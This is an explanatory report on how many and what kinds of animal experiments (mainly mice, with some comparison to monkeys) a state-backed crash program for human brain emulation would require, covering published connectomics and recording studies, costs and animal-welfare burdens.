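# Animal experiments in a crash brain emulation program

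## What brain emulation is and why it would need animals

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by running the same internal processes as the brain. Neuroscientists have built partial models for worms, fish larvae and flies, but nobody has a complete one for any animal. The idea interests people who worry about advanced AI, because an emulated human would be a digital mind that starts out with human values. Some of them propose that governments pause development of the most capable AI systems and use the time to pursue human emulation through a crash program, a state-backed effort that uses more money and parallel work to go faster. Such a program would have to begin with animals, because to get the data, researchers must open the skull, genetically alter neurons and finally cut the brain into slices.

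### How an emulation differs from a simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. The distinction follows a 2008 roadmap by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs, whatever its internal workings. An emulation gives those outputs because it implements the target's own causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there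 is none.

Nobody yet knows how detailed the "chosen level" must be. A modeller might stop at neurons and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) or go down to the proteins in the cell membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) among the features whose importance remains poorly understood. If a feature turns out to matter, researchers would need to measure it in animals too.

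Their floor for calling something an emulation at all is the "minimal brain emulation". The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five conditions:

- The model includes approximately all the brain's neurons.
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which that shows single synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, with no account of the cell's shape.
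- The model runs on the timescale of spikes, the millisecond electrical pulses that neurons send.

The report defines "whole brain" as at least 90 percent of the neurons, while the web edition uses 95 percent. A model can meet all five conditions and still be a poor copy, since its faithfulness depends on how well its predictions match a real brain.

The five conditions do not include learning. Max Schons, one of the report's authors, argues in his own essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, that a viable emulation must also model the changes in wiring that activity causes, along with some non-neuronal cells and hormones. A model without these wiring changes could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but form no new memories, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay that draws heavily on the report. Meeting the stricter standard would probably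 require more animals. Microscopes that resolve a full wiring map destroy the tissue, so each brain can be mapped only once. To learn how wiring changes over a week, a team would have to compare brains from different animals.

### From a living animal to a model

The work needs three capabilities: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and modelling. For any one animal they come in that order.

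While the animal is alive, researchers measure what its neurons do. They can insert electrodes, which record individual spikes from hundreds to a few thousand neurons but damage the tissue they pass through. Or they can engineer the neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and film them through a microscope. This method, calcium imaging, has recorded about one million neurons in the mouse cortex, though it is too slow to distinguish single spikes in many types of neuron. The equipment usually requires the animal's head to be fixed in place.

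Recording alone leaves cause and effect unclear, because two neurons may fire together when one drives the other or when a third drives both. Researchers therefore also perturb the brain, switching chosen neurons on or off and watching how the rest respond. The main tool is optogenetics, which gives neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that light can control them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues (2023) on the worm *C. elegans*, which tested how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often took routes that the worm's wiring diagram, available since 1986, did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone does not settle how a brain behaves, even in the worm, which is the easiest case.

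Researchers next map the brain, which requires killing the animal. They preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. Electron microscopes show shape but little chemistry, so some laboratories instead swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses. This method keeps the labels that mark particular proteins.

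The modelling happens entirely on computers. Each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable values, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing. Modellers connect the neurons according to the connectome, fit the values to some of the recordings, and test the model against the rest. They can also give the model a virtual body and compare its movements with the animal's.

Recordings and a map from the same individual are the most useful combination, but Zanichelli and colleagues call such data sets exceptionally rare. If a team discovers afterwards that it failed to label an important protein, it needs another animal because the first brain is no longer available.

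Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Schons recounts that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, so the model falls well short of a minimal emulation. A fly model from Berkeley in the same year used the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons. Its activity in response to simulated sugar matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, but most of the virtual brain stayed silent and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the project's short overview, identifies the supply of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

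### Why people cannot supply the data

Methods that leave the skull closed, such as functional MRI and EEG, cannot pick out single neurons. Electrodes inside the brain can, but they sample very small volumes of tissue, and researchers use them in people only in clinical settings. Optogenetics requires a foreign gene in the neurons. Doctors insert such genes in people only in small trials that aim to restore sight, and no one could justify inserting them throughout a healthy brain to collect data.

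Brain structure, by contrast, can be studied in people who donate their brains after death. The obstacle is scale, since the largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* describes full synaptic mapping of a human brain as far beyond present technical and economic means. Even if more money made this possible, the program would have a complete wiring diagram of one dead person's brain and almost no record of how that person's neurons behaved.

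Filling that gap requires structure-to-function inference, which means predicting how neurons behave from their wiring and molecules without recording them. Researchers can check the rules for these predictions only in a brain where they have measured both structure and activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn the rules in worms, fish larvae and flies, where near-complete measurement is feasible, and then apply them to larger brains that researchers can map but only sparsely record.

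How many mammals this plan needs depends on how well the rules carry over from one species to another. If a rule learned in flies held in human cortex, a few mice might be enough to confirm it. In the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects work on smaller-brained animals to help develop the technology but doubts that its findings would transfer reliably. The less reliably they transfer, the more of the work moves to animals whose brains resemble ours.

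### The ladder of species

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and their web edition. The researchers cover five species and mention marmosets and rhesus macaques only as relevant animals they had no room to include. The two monkey counts are rounded from work that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published in 2007.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map at synaptic resolution | Most neurons recorded at once |
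|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, about ten data sets | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million |
| Marmoset | 630 million | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
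| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Small patches, in patients |

The jump in neuron count from fly to mouse is about 500-fold, and from mouse to human about 1,200-fold. A macaque would split the second jump into steps of roughly 90 and 13. The simplest argument for including monkeys is that these smaller steps would be more cautious, though nobody has shown that emulation is impossible without them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls for at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before anyone attempts a human one. It adds that a careful program might also validate its methods on species in between, such as monkeys.

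### The case for a crash program, and the problem of time

Anna Salamon of MIRI presented an early version of the case in a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking.) She began with the difficulty of giving a machine-built mind goals that leave room for people. We would know more about what to expect from emulations, because they copy particular individuals along with their values. They could also run fast. If one country led the race by four years and its emulated researchers thought a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. Salamon did not regard emulation as a stable end point, since emulated researchers would eventually build AGI, but she thought it probably improved the odds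 of a good outcome.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, later proposed a concrete "moonshot" that he said might produce "human uploads before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser gives two reasons for its appeal: uploaded safety researchers could run faster, and a mind of human origin might be more reliably guaranteed to have good values than a language model. Schons took up emulation mainly to limit the harms of advanced AI, but is now less certain that it would, given how fast AI is moving.

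By his own forecast, emulation may come after AGI. He expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", whereas the 2026 essay on the AI transition puts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. Salamon, too, was least sure whether emulation could be made to come first. She also pointed out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience help people who want to build brain-like AI.

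A pause is meant to answer this objection by halting AI development. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* accepts this reasoning and finds emulation valuable only in one narrow scenario, in which a global moratorium on AI is in place. The moratorium would have to last long enough for emulation to be developed, but *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, argues that such a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Arms-control treaties tend to lapse, either side might hide some chips, and better chips and algorithms would gradually let smaller groups train dangerous systems. A human emulation could be completed in that time only if funding greatly shortened the schedule.

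Some steps are hard to speed up with money. Tissue takes weeks to prepare. The rules for neurons have to work before a test on mice means much, and the mouse test has to work before anyone scans a human brain. A program in a hurry could experiment on more animals in parallel, or skip a species and accept the risk.

The best-known 2026 proposals for slowing AI would use the time for something other than brain emulation. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Plan A, which Semafor described as a temporary pause of frontier research, would hold AI at the level of top human experts for about ten years and use closely guarded AI systems to work on safety.

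MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, the strictest of these proposals, mentions allowing time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds but does not mention emulation. The draft would also bring a human emulation under inspection, whatever its purpose, because it requires monitoring for any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Schons estimates that even a very simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors. The crash program is an idea from talks and essays, and an actual pause agreement would still need to provide for it.

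### The ethical starting point

Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they do not examine ethical and social considerations. The usual ethical framework for animal experiments is the 3Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959 and European Union law has since adopted. Replacement means using a method without live animals wherever one will do, reduction means using no more animals than are needed to answer the question, and refinement means changing procedures and housing so that each animal suffers less.

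## Mouse studies: wiring maps, brain recordings and the number of animals

Judging whether a program uses more animals than it needs requires knowing what its experiments are and how many mice each one takes. Laboratories already run two kinds of mouse experiment that a crash program would have to repeat on a far larger scale. In a structure-and-function experiment, researchers record the activity of neurons in a small block of brain and then map the wiring of that block. In an electrode survey, they record a sample of neurons throughout the brain without mapping the wiring.

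### One cubic millimetre, from surgery to wiring map

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a consortium that started in 2016 under the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has now produced what its members consider a first draft of such a dataset. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from about 75,000 neurons in one male mouse and a reconstruction of the tissue around them. The block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, roughly 0.2 percent of the brain.

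The mouse carried two added genes that made its excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire) glow when active. When it was 64 days old, the team anaesthetised it, injected a painkiller, numbed the scalp and cut away about a square centimetre of skin. They fixed a steel mount to the skull with dental cement, drilled out a disc of bone four millimetres across, opened the membrane underneath and sealed the hole with glass.

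Imaging started eleven days later. The team clamped the mount to keep the mouse's head still while leaving it free to walk on a treadmill, and placed a screen 15 centimetres from its left eye. During each scan of about 84 minutes, the screen showed ten-second clips from feature films, sports videos and computer-generated scenes, plus some artificial moving patterns. Six of the clips played ten times in every scan. The repeats served as a quality check, because if a neuron responds differently each time to the same clip, either the image is poor or the mouse is not attending.

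The microscope could image about half a millimetre into the cortex and covered only a few depths at a time, so the data set needed 14 scans, which together lasted nearly 20 hours. The team completed 19 scans in six days. If the other five were equally long, the mouse spent an average of almost four and a half hours a day with its head clamped.

The mouse went by overnight air freight to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where staff killed it a week after the last session by pumping a chemical fixative through its heart. It was 87 days old and had lived for 23 days after surgery. The staff cut out a slice containing the recorded region, soaked it in osmium and lead so that cell membranes would show up under an electron microscope, and set it in resin.

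Cutting the block into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, took 12 days. People worked in shifts around the clock, ready to stop the machine, because a thin nerve fibre can't be followed across a gap of several missing sections. The team still lost neighbouring sections twice, once when some landed on damaged film and once when the knife bumped the block. They left the affected region, more than a quarter of the sections, out of the reconstruction. Five electron microscopes photographed the sections over about six months and produced two petabytes of images.

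Software then aligned the images, traced the cells and found 524 million synapses. It accurately traced dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. It did much worse on axons, the thin fibres that carry signals away, which people have to correct. An axon takes 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to about two weeks. By September 2024 proofreaders had made more than a million edits but had worked on the axons of only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons that the software and its users had separated from their neighbours.

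Researchers also have to match the recordings to the wiring map cell by cell. Experts did this by hand for 15,439 neurons. Automated matching roughly doubled the number and agreed with the experts 83 to 90 percent of the time. Researchers therefore know both the activity and the full local wiring of only a small fraction of the 75,000 neurons.

All of the published data came from one mouse, but the team operated on 31. They selected eight based on how well the surgery and recovery had gone, whether blood vessels blocked the view, and how well the tissue was extracted and stained. They then sectioned one of the eight.

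Bae and colleagues also explain why recordings and wiring should come from the same animal. In a fly, a cell type often consists of a few neurons that behave alike in every fly, so a wiring diagram from one fly is useful to people recording from another. A mammalian cell type contains a huge number of cells, and each may prefer a different stimulus, so knowing a mouse neuron's type does not tell a modeller what it responds to. A program can therefore apply less of what it learns from one mouse to another than fly researchers can between flies, which has a large effect on how many mice it needs.

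### Electrode surveys of the whole brain

Light scatters in brain tissue, so optical imaging can't pick out single cells in most of a living mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the limit at about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface, but electrodes can go deeper.

The widest survey comes from the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a collaboration that pooled recordings from 12 laboratories in Europe and the United States. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) gives final counts of 139 mice (94 male and 45 female) and 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts carrying hundreds of recording sites. Older descriptions give 115 mice and 547 insertions, the totals for an earlier release. The probes passed through 279 brain areas in the left forebrain and midbrain and the right hindbrain and cerebellum.

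All the mice learned the same task, so the laboratories could pool their data. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a small wheel with its front paws. The mouse received a drop of water for a correct answer, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. For long stretches the pattern appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, so the mouse could improve its guesses by learning which side was currently favoured. Sessions averaged 645 trials.

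The survey yielded 621,733 "units", each a set of spikes that software attributes to one source, which may be several neurons close together. Only 75,708 units passed strict quality checks as well-isolated single neurons, about 108 per probe. These mice also died, because the researchers imaged each brain in thin sections at the end to see where the probes had been.

The Allen Institute's Visual Behavior survey concentrated on fewer areas. According to the institute's *Neuropixels*, it contains 153 sessions from 81 mice, with up to six probes in the brain at once. The probes targeted six areas of visual cortex and usually also reached parts of the thalamus, hippocampus and midbrain. The mice watched a stream of pictures and earned water by responding when the picture changed. Some carried a gene that made one class of inhibitory neuron sensitive to light, and the researchers flashed blue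 light at the end of the session to help identify those cells. The institute's *Visual Behavior* reports a total of about 200,000 units.

A modeller can use these surveys to check whether a simulated brain area fires at realistic rates and at the right moments in a task. The surveys cannot show why a particular neuron fired, because nobody mapped the connections of the recorded cells. Both surveys recorded only mice that were turning a wheel or watching pictures with their heads fixed, while a faithful emulation would also have to fight, mate, nurse pups and find its way home.

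### What a whole mouse connectome would cost

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, describes a complete wiring map of a mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. With 2023 technology, correcting the mapping software's errors by hand might take about 100,000 person-years.

The costs are less certain than they look when people quote them. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing a competing method, adapted these figures from Wellcome's report:

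- Imaging would cost $300 million over five years.
- Aligning the images and tracing the cells by software would cost $400 million a year for two years.
- Proofreading would cost $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years.

E11 Bio gives a total of $7 billion to $21 billion, but $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years comes to $14 billion to $30 billion for proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports the same Wellcome estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion. The safest reading is a cost on the order of ten billion dollars, nearly all of it for proofreading. This fits the labour estimate of 100,000 person-years reasonably well, since $7 billion to $21 billion works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

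Imaging a whole mouse brain would require a large but conceivable number of microscopes. MICrONS used five microscopes for six months to image a little under a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a brain of 450 cubic millimetres in five years would take about 240 microscopes. Newer machines scan with 91 electron beams at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 such machines could image a whole mouse brain in the same time.

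The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has been funding the step in between. In 2023 it launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million program of 11 projects to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. A $33 million project led by Harvard set out to reconstruct ten cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus. Another, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres of a loop linking the cortex with deeper structures, using two of the 91-beam microscopes. If two microscopes need the full five years for ten cubic millimetres, a whole brain would need about 90 in the same time, so the estimate of 40 to 50 must assume some improvement. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have hit the Harvard project in early 2025, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work is continuing without NIH support. A state-backed crash program would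 not depend on the same grants.

Software has improved more than funding since Wellcome's report. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the latest methods cut key tracing errors at least tenfold, which brings the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole brain, the E11 figures would imply a total of about $1.4 billion. It may not, because the same researchers still describe the labour of proofreading an entire mouse brain as prohibitive, even with AI doing the first pass. A whole brain also contains long axons that a cubic millimetre cuts off at the edge.

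Light microscopy of swollen tissue is the other route to a cheaper map. A team using a method called LICONN imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. At that speed, one microscope would take about 330 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 67 microscopes would take five years, not counting tissue preparation. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses viruses to give neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, so that software can recognise when two separated pieces of axon belong to the same cell. In a small piece of hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with PRISM than with single-colour labelling. PRISM also requires an extra procedure on each mouse, which must receive the viruses while it is alive.

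Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain and has already demonstrated a virtual fly. Critics doubt how much the fly proves, and published fly models give good reasons for doubt. The 2024 Berkeley model has one adjustable value, which scales the strength of every synapse equally. Its makers set that value by stimulating sugar-sensing cells and matching the response of one feeding neuron. The model then got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, but most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming. The virtual bodies come from separate projects, in which researchers trained a controller to produce a realistic walk. A virtual fly's convincing walk may therefore come mostly from such a controller and very little from the wiring diagram. No wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain exists yet.

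### Three estimates of the number of mice

The figures below are calculations from the published experiments, not forecasts by any laboratory. They assume a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres and 70 million neurons, and they use each survey's average yield per mouse. "MICrONS losses" means operating on 31 animals for each one imaged by electron microscopy.

| What the mice would supply | Calculation | Mice |
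|---|---|---|
| One whole-brain connectome | 1 brain | 1 |
| The same, with MICrONS losses | 1 × 31 | 31 |
| Activity and wiring for every cubic millimetre | 450 ÷ 1 per mouse | 450 |
| The same, with MICrONS losses | 450 × 31 | 14,000 |
| One recording of every neuron, at the Allen yield | 70 million ÷ 2,470 | 28,000 |
| The same, at the IBL yield for all units | 70 million ÷ 4,470 | 16,000 |
| The same, counting only well-isolated IBL neurons | 70 million ÷ 545 | 128,000 |

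**A connectome alone** requires one good brain, plus any that the team spoils in earlier attempts. Many of the losses in MICrONS were related to the glass window, which a project that only maps wiring does not need. But MICrONS only had to stain a slice 1.2 millimetres thick, and keeping every region of a whole brain intact is harder.

A single map shows one animal of one sex at one age. Neuron counts in mice rise from about 57 million at four weeks to 69 million at 15 weeks. Experience also alters wiring, and even genetically identical mice in standard cages develop lasting differences in anxiety and sociability. Mapping five males and five females at each of three ages would take 30 brains, not counting losses. At anything like a billion dollars per brain, cost would limit the number of maps long before the supply of mice did.

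Wellcome's report recommends mapping the whole brain and also many smaller volumes, from mice in which researchers have first imaged activity or labelled molecules. If each mouse provided one cubic millimetre of wiring aligned with those data, covering the entire brain would take 450 successful animals. At the MICrONS rate of loss, it would take 14,000 animals in total. An experienced team would surely do better, and would need 1,350 if one operation in three succeeded.

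The greatest weakness of this estimate is that most of the 450 blocks lie deeper than a microscope can see in a living brain. Reaching them would mean removing tissue or pushing a lens through it, which damages the circuits above. The blocks would also come from 450 different mice, so an axon leaving one block could not be followed into the next. MICrONS recorded only excitatory neurons, and none in the deepest layer of the cortex. Repeating the set in both sexes would double the number of mice, and adding a second age group would double it again.

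Recording every neuron once would take 28,000 mice at the Allen yield. That number falls to 16,000 if every IBL unit counts as a neuron and rises to 128,000 if only well-isolated neurons count. Most of the Allen mice were recorded on two days, and any neuron that a probe picked up on both would inflate the Allen yield.

The calculation also assumes that no two probes sample the same spot, which nobody could arrange in practice. If the probes landed at random, 28,000 mice would cover about 63 percent of the brain's neurons, because a fraction 1/*e* would be missed by chance. Covering 95 percent would take three times as many mice, about 85,000. Imaging would need far fewer if light could reach the whole brain. At the record of about one million neurons in one mouse, 70 mice would be enough, but that recording covered only neurons near the surface and took only two images a second.

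Recording every neuron once serves only as a benchmark for comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues consider whole-brain recording at this level physically infeasible in mice and would instead infer function from structure. One recording in one task would provide little information about how a neuron behaves in sleep or fear. A neuron in one mouse also has no exact counterpart in another, so 28,000 partial samples could not be combined into a complete record of any individual.

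None of the three estimates includes perturbation. Testing every pair of neurons in a mouse would take about five quadrillion tests. For the fly, Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the connectome to skip all unconnected pairs, which would cut the number of measurements about ten-thousandfold. A similar reduction in the mouse would still leave hundreds of billions of tests. Any real program would test a small sample, probably in mice it was already recording, so perturbation might lengthen the experiments on each mouse more than it increases the number of mice.

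Breeding produces mice that no experiment uses. The MICrONS mouse needed two altered genes. When each parent carries a single copy of one of them, only a quarter of the pups inherit both, so 28,000 experimental mice would require more than 110,000 births. A laboratory that wants only males can use just one pup in eight. The surplus is smaller when each parent carries two copies of its altered gene, because all the pups then inherit both genes.

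European laboratories use far more mice than this. The European Commission's statistics for the early 2020s show roughly four million mice used a year in the EU and Norway, not counting animals that breeders kill unused. A total of 28,000 mice is about 0.7 percent of one year's use, or 0.07 percent a year if spread over a decade, and 128,000 would be about 3 percent of a single year. The supply of mice would not limit a program, but a shortage of skilled people might, because recording from 28,000 mice would take about 350 projects the size of the Allen survey.

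### What mapping and recording do to a mouse

The procedure can be short for a mouse that supplies only a wiring map. Laboratories normally put the mouse under deep anaesthesia before pumping in the fixative, so it need not suffer much before it dies. All the later work, from staining to years of proofreading, takes place after its death. A method such as PRISM adds an injection and some recovery time.

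The mouse must be awake for recording, and usually has to live with an implant for weeks. *Sequential visual stimuli increase high frequency power in the visual cortex* describes a typical preparation, for six mice in Berlin. Ten days before recording, the researchers cemented a post to each mouse's skull under anaesthesia. They put a painkiller in the drinking water from the day before surgery until three days after it. They then got the mice used to having their heads held, working up from 30 seconds to two hours over five to seven days, which suggests that mice do not accept restraint immediately.

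It is hard to tell how much distress remains after that. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a companion paper to the main MICrONS study, reports that the mice quickly got used to head fixation and could walk, groom and shift their posture. However, this is a remark in the methods section, not a measurement of stress. A mouse that walks and grooms is not frozen with fear, but it may still be uncomfortable. The MICrONS mice also lived alone from before their surgery until imaging ended, which is a real hardship for a social species.

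Laboratories that reward mice with water usually restrict how much they drink at other times, because water motivates a mouse only if it is thirsty. The training is also long. *Diversity of omission responses to visual images across brain-wide regions*, which analyses the Allen recordings, describes one hour of training a day through several stages. Before recording, a mouse had to perform well in three consecutive sessions and average more than 120 rewards per session. The MICrONS mouse did not go through this, because it only had to watch videos. A program could avoid making many of its mice thirsty by recording them during passive viewing or free movement, but it would then learn less about how the brain makes decisions.

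Some mice spend much of their lives in such experiments. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* analyses an earlier IBL release of 115 mice, which were between 13 and 122 weeks old on the day of recording, with a median of 26 weeks. Laboratory mice typically live two to three years. The ages do not show how long each mouse had been in training, so they are only an upper limit on its time in the experiment.

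A program that tried to use fewer mice would probably impose a greater burden on each one. Surgeons can replace most of the bone over the cortex with a curved glass window, which stays clear for at least 11 weeks and gives access to around a million neurons. One such mouse could supply as much data as many animals with small windows, but it would undergo a bigger operation and spend many more days in a head clamp. Reduction and refinement conflict here, and the 3Rs don't specify how to weigh one against the other.

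## Monkey studies: what they would add and what is done to the animals

Researchers could finish all the mouse work and still not know whether their rules for predicting how neurons behave apply to people. In monkeys, they can record neurons for months, switch them on and off, and afterwards map the same tissue. How useful that would be depends on how much mouse and monkey brains differ and how much researchers could learn from people instead.

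### How a monkey's cortex differs from a mouse's

The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of areas with different functions, and these areas connect differently in mice and monkeys. To find the connections, researchers inject a tracer into one area of a living animal's cortex. Axons that end there take up the tracer and carry it back to their cell bodies. After the animal's death, any labelled cell found outside the injected area shows a connection to that area.

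*The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) compares maps that two groups made in this way with matching methods. Density, the number of connections that exist between areas divided by the number that could exist, is 0.97 in the mouse and 0.62 in both monkey species. Nearly every area of the mouse cortex therefore connects directly to every other. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has links to frontal areas and areas for other senses in the mouse, but in monkeys it connects almost exclusively to other visual areas. The matching methods matter because earlier density estimates for the macaque alone ranged from 0.05 to 0.58.

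The layout of visual cortex also differs between rodents and monkeys. In cats and monkeys, neurons that respond to lines of the same orientation sit together in columns. Bopp, da Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Pyramidal Cells Make Specific Connections onto Smooth (GABAergic) Neurons*, describe the arrangement in rodents as essentially random, and infer that the upper layers must be wired differently. This difference matters because a program would start from the MICrONS data, which come from mouse visual cortex.

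The number of synapses on each neuron is harder to compare. Wildenberg, Rosen and colleagues used electron microscopy to count synapses on matching mouse and macaque neurons in the upper layers of primary visual cortex, and found that the macaque neurons received about four times fewer inputs (*Primate neuronal connections are sparse as compared to mouse*, 2020). The final paper, from 2021, gives a range of two to five times fewer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*, and is based on 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons. A modeller who used mouse synapse counts for this part of a monkey's brain would give each neuron several times too many synapses.

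It would be a mistake to extend that result to the whole cortex. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (Loomba and colleagues, 2022) reports that a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, receives a total of about 12,000 synapses in mice and about 15,000 in people. The human samples came from the temporal and frontal lobes, not from visual cortex, and in primates the area sampled makes a large difference. Spines are the small outgrowths where most excitatory synapses sit, and *Pyramidal Neurons Are Not Generalizable Building Blocks of Cortical Networks* reports that neurons in the macaque's lateral prefrontal cortex have about five times as many of them as neurons in its primary visual cortex. According to *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, mouse neurons have more spines than neurons in macaque visual cortex but fewer than those in macaque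 prefrontal cortex, and researchers have found no comparable gradient between areas in the mouse.

Researchers who have measured spines in one area of mouse cortex can make a fair guess about the next area, but those working on monkeys have to sample many areas, which affects the number of animals used.

The inhibitory neurons differ more clearly. Loomba and colleagues compared tissue from one macaque and two human patients with five mouse data sets. The pool of inhibitory neurons was about 2.5 times larger in the primates, and most of the increase was in cells that preferentially inhibit other inhibitory cells. As a result, the network of neurons that inhibit one another is about ten times larger in people than in mice, where it barely exists, so researchers cannot learn from mice how it behaves. However, this evidence comes from only three primates, and studies disagree about a related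 measure. Wildenberg and colleagues found the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory inputs to be half as high in macaques as in mice, whereas Loomba and colleagues found it almost unchanged in the areas they examined.

The cell types themselves are more alike across species. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (2021) compares gene activity in more than 450,000 cell nuclei and reports broadly the same set of cell types in all three species, with more similarity between closer relatives. However, *Single cell spatial transcriptome reveals cell type organization in the macaque cortex* sorts cells from 143 regions into 264 types, some of which occur in macaques and people but not in mice.

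### Testing predictions on a brain closer to ours

These differences matter to an emulation program only if they change how neurons behave. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* gives a reason to think that some do. It describes a computer model of how the mouse cortex holds a piece of information in working memory. Standard measures of how well connected an area is failed to predict which areas would stay active, and predictions succeeded only when they took into account which types of cell the connections reached.

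Excitatory synapses use fast AMPA receptors and slower NMDA receptors, and the balance between the two affects how long activity lasts. According to the same paper, this balance is roughly constant across the mouse cortex but varies from area to area in primates. A model with a fixed balance could pass every test on mice and still be badly wrong about primate prefrontal cortex.

Monkeys would let researchers catch such an error. A team could learn its rules in mice, map a small block of monkey cortex, predict how its neurons behave, and compare the predictions with recordings from the living animal. If the predictions failed, the team would find out before anyone relied on the rules in a human model. The test does not require a map of the whole monkey brain.

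Some rules carry over to humans only after rescaling, and data from several species help to work out the scaling. In the cortex, the frequency of connections falls with distance *d* approximately as *e*^(−λ*d*), where λ sets the rate of decline. Magrou and colleagues report that this rule holds in mice, rats, marmosets and macaques, although λ changes with brain size. Theodoni and colleagues used the four species to extrapolate a human value of 0.1 per millimetre, which means that connections become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra centimetre. Without the monkey data, they would have had only mice and rats to extrapolate from.

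In at least one respect, measurements from monkeys of different sizes are a better guide to people than extrapolation from mice. Neurons in primary visual cortex are larger and have more spines in rodents with larger brains, but stay about the same size in primates, according to *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched*. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that the human cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain of our size.

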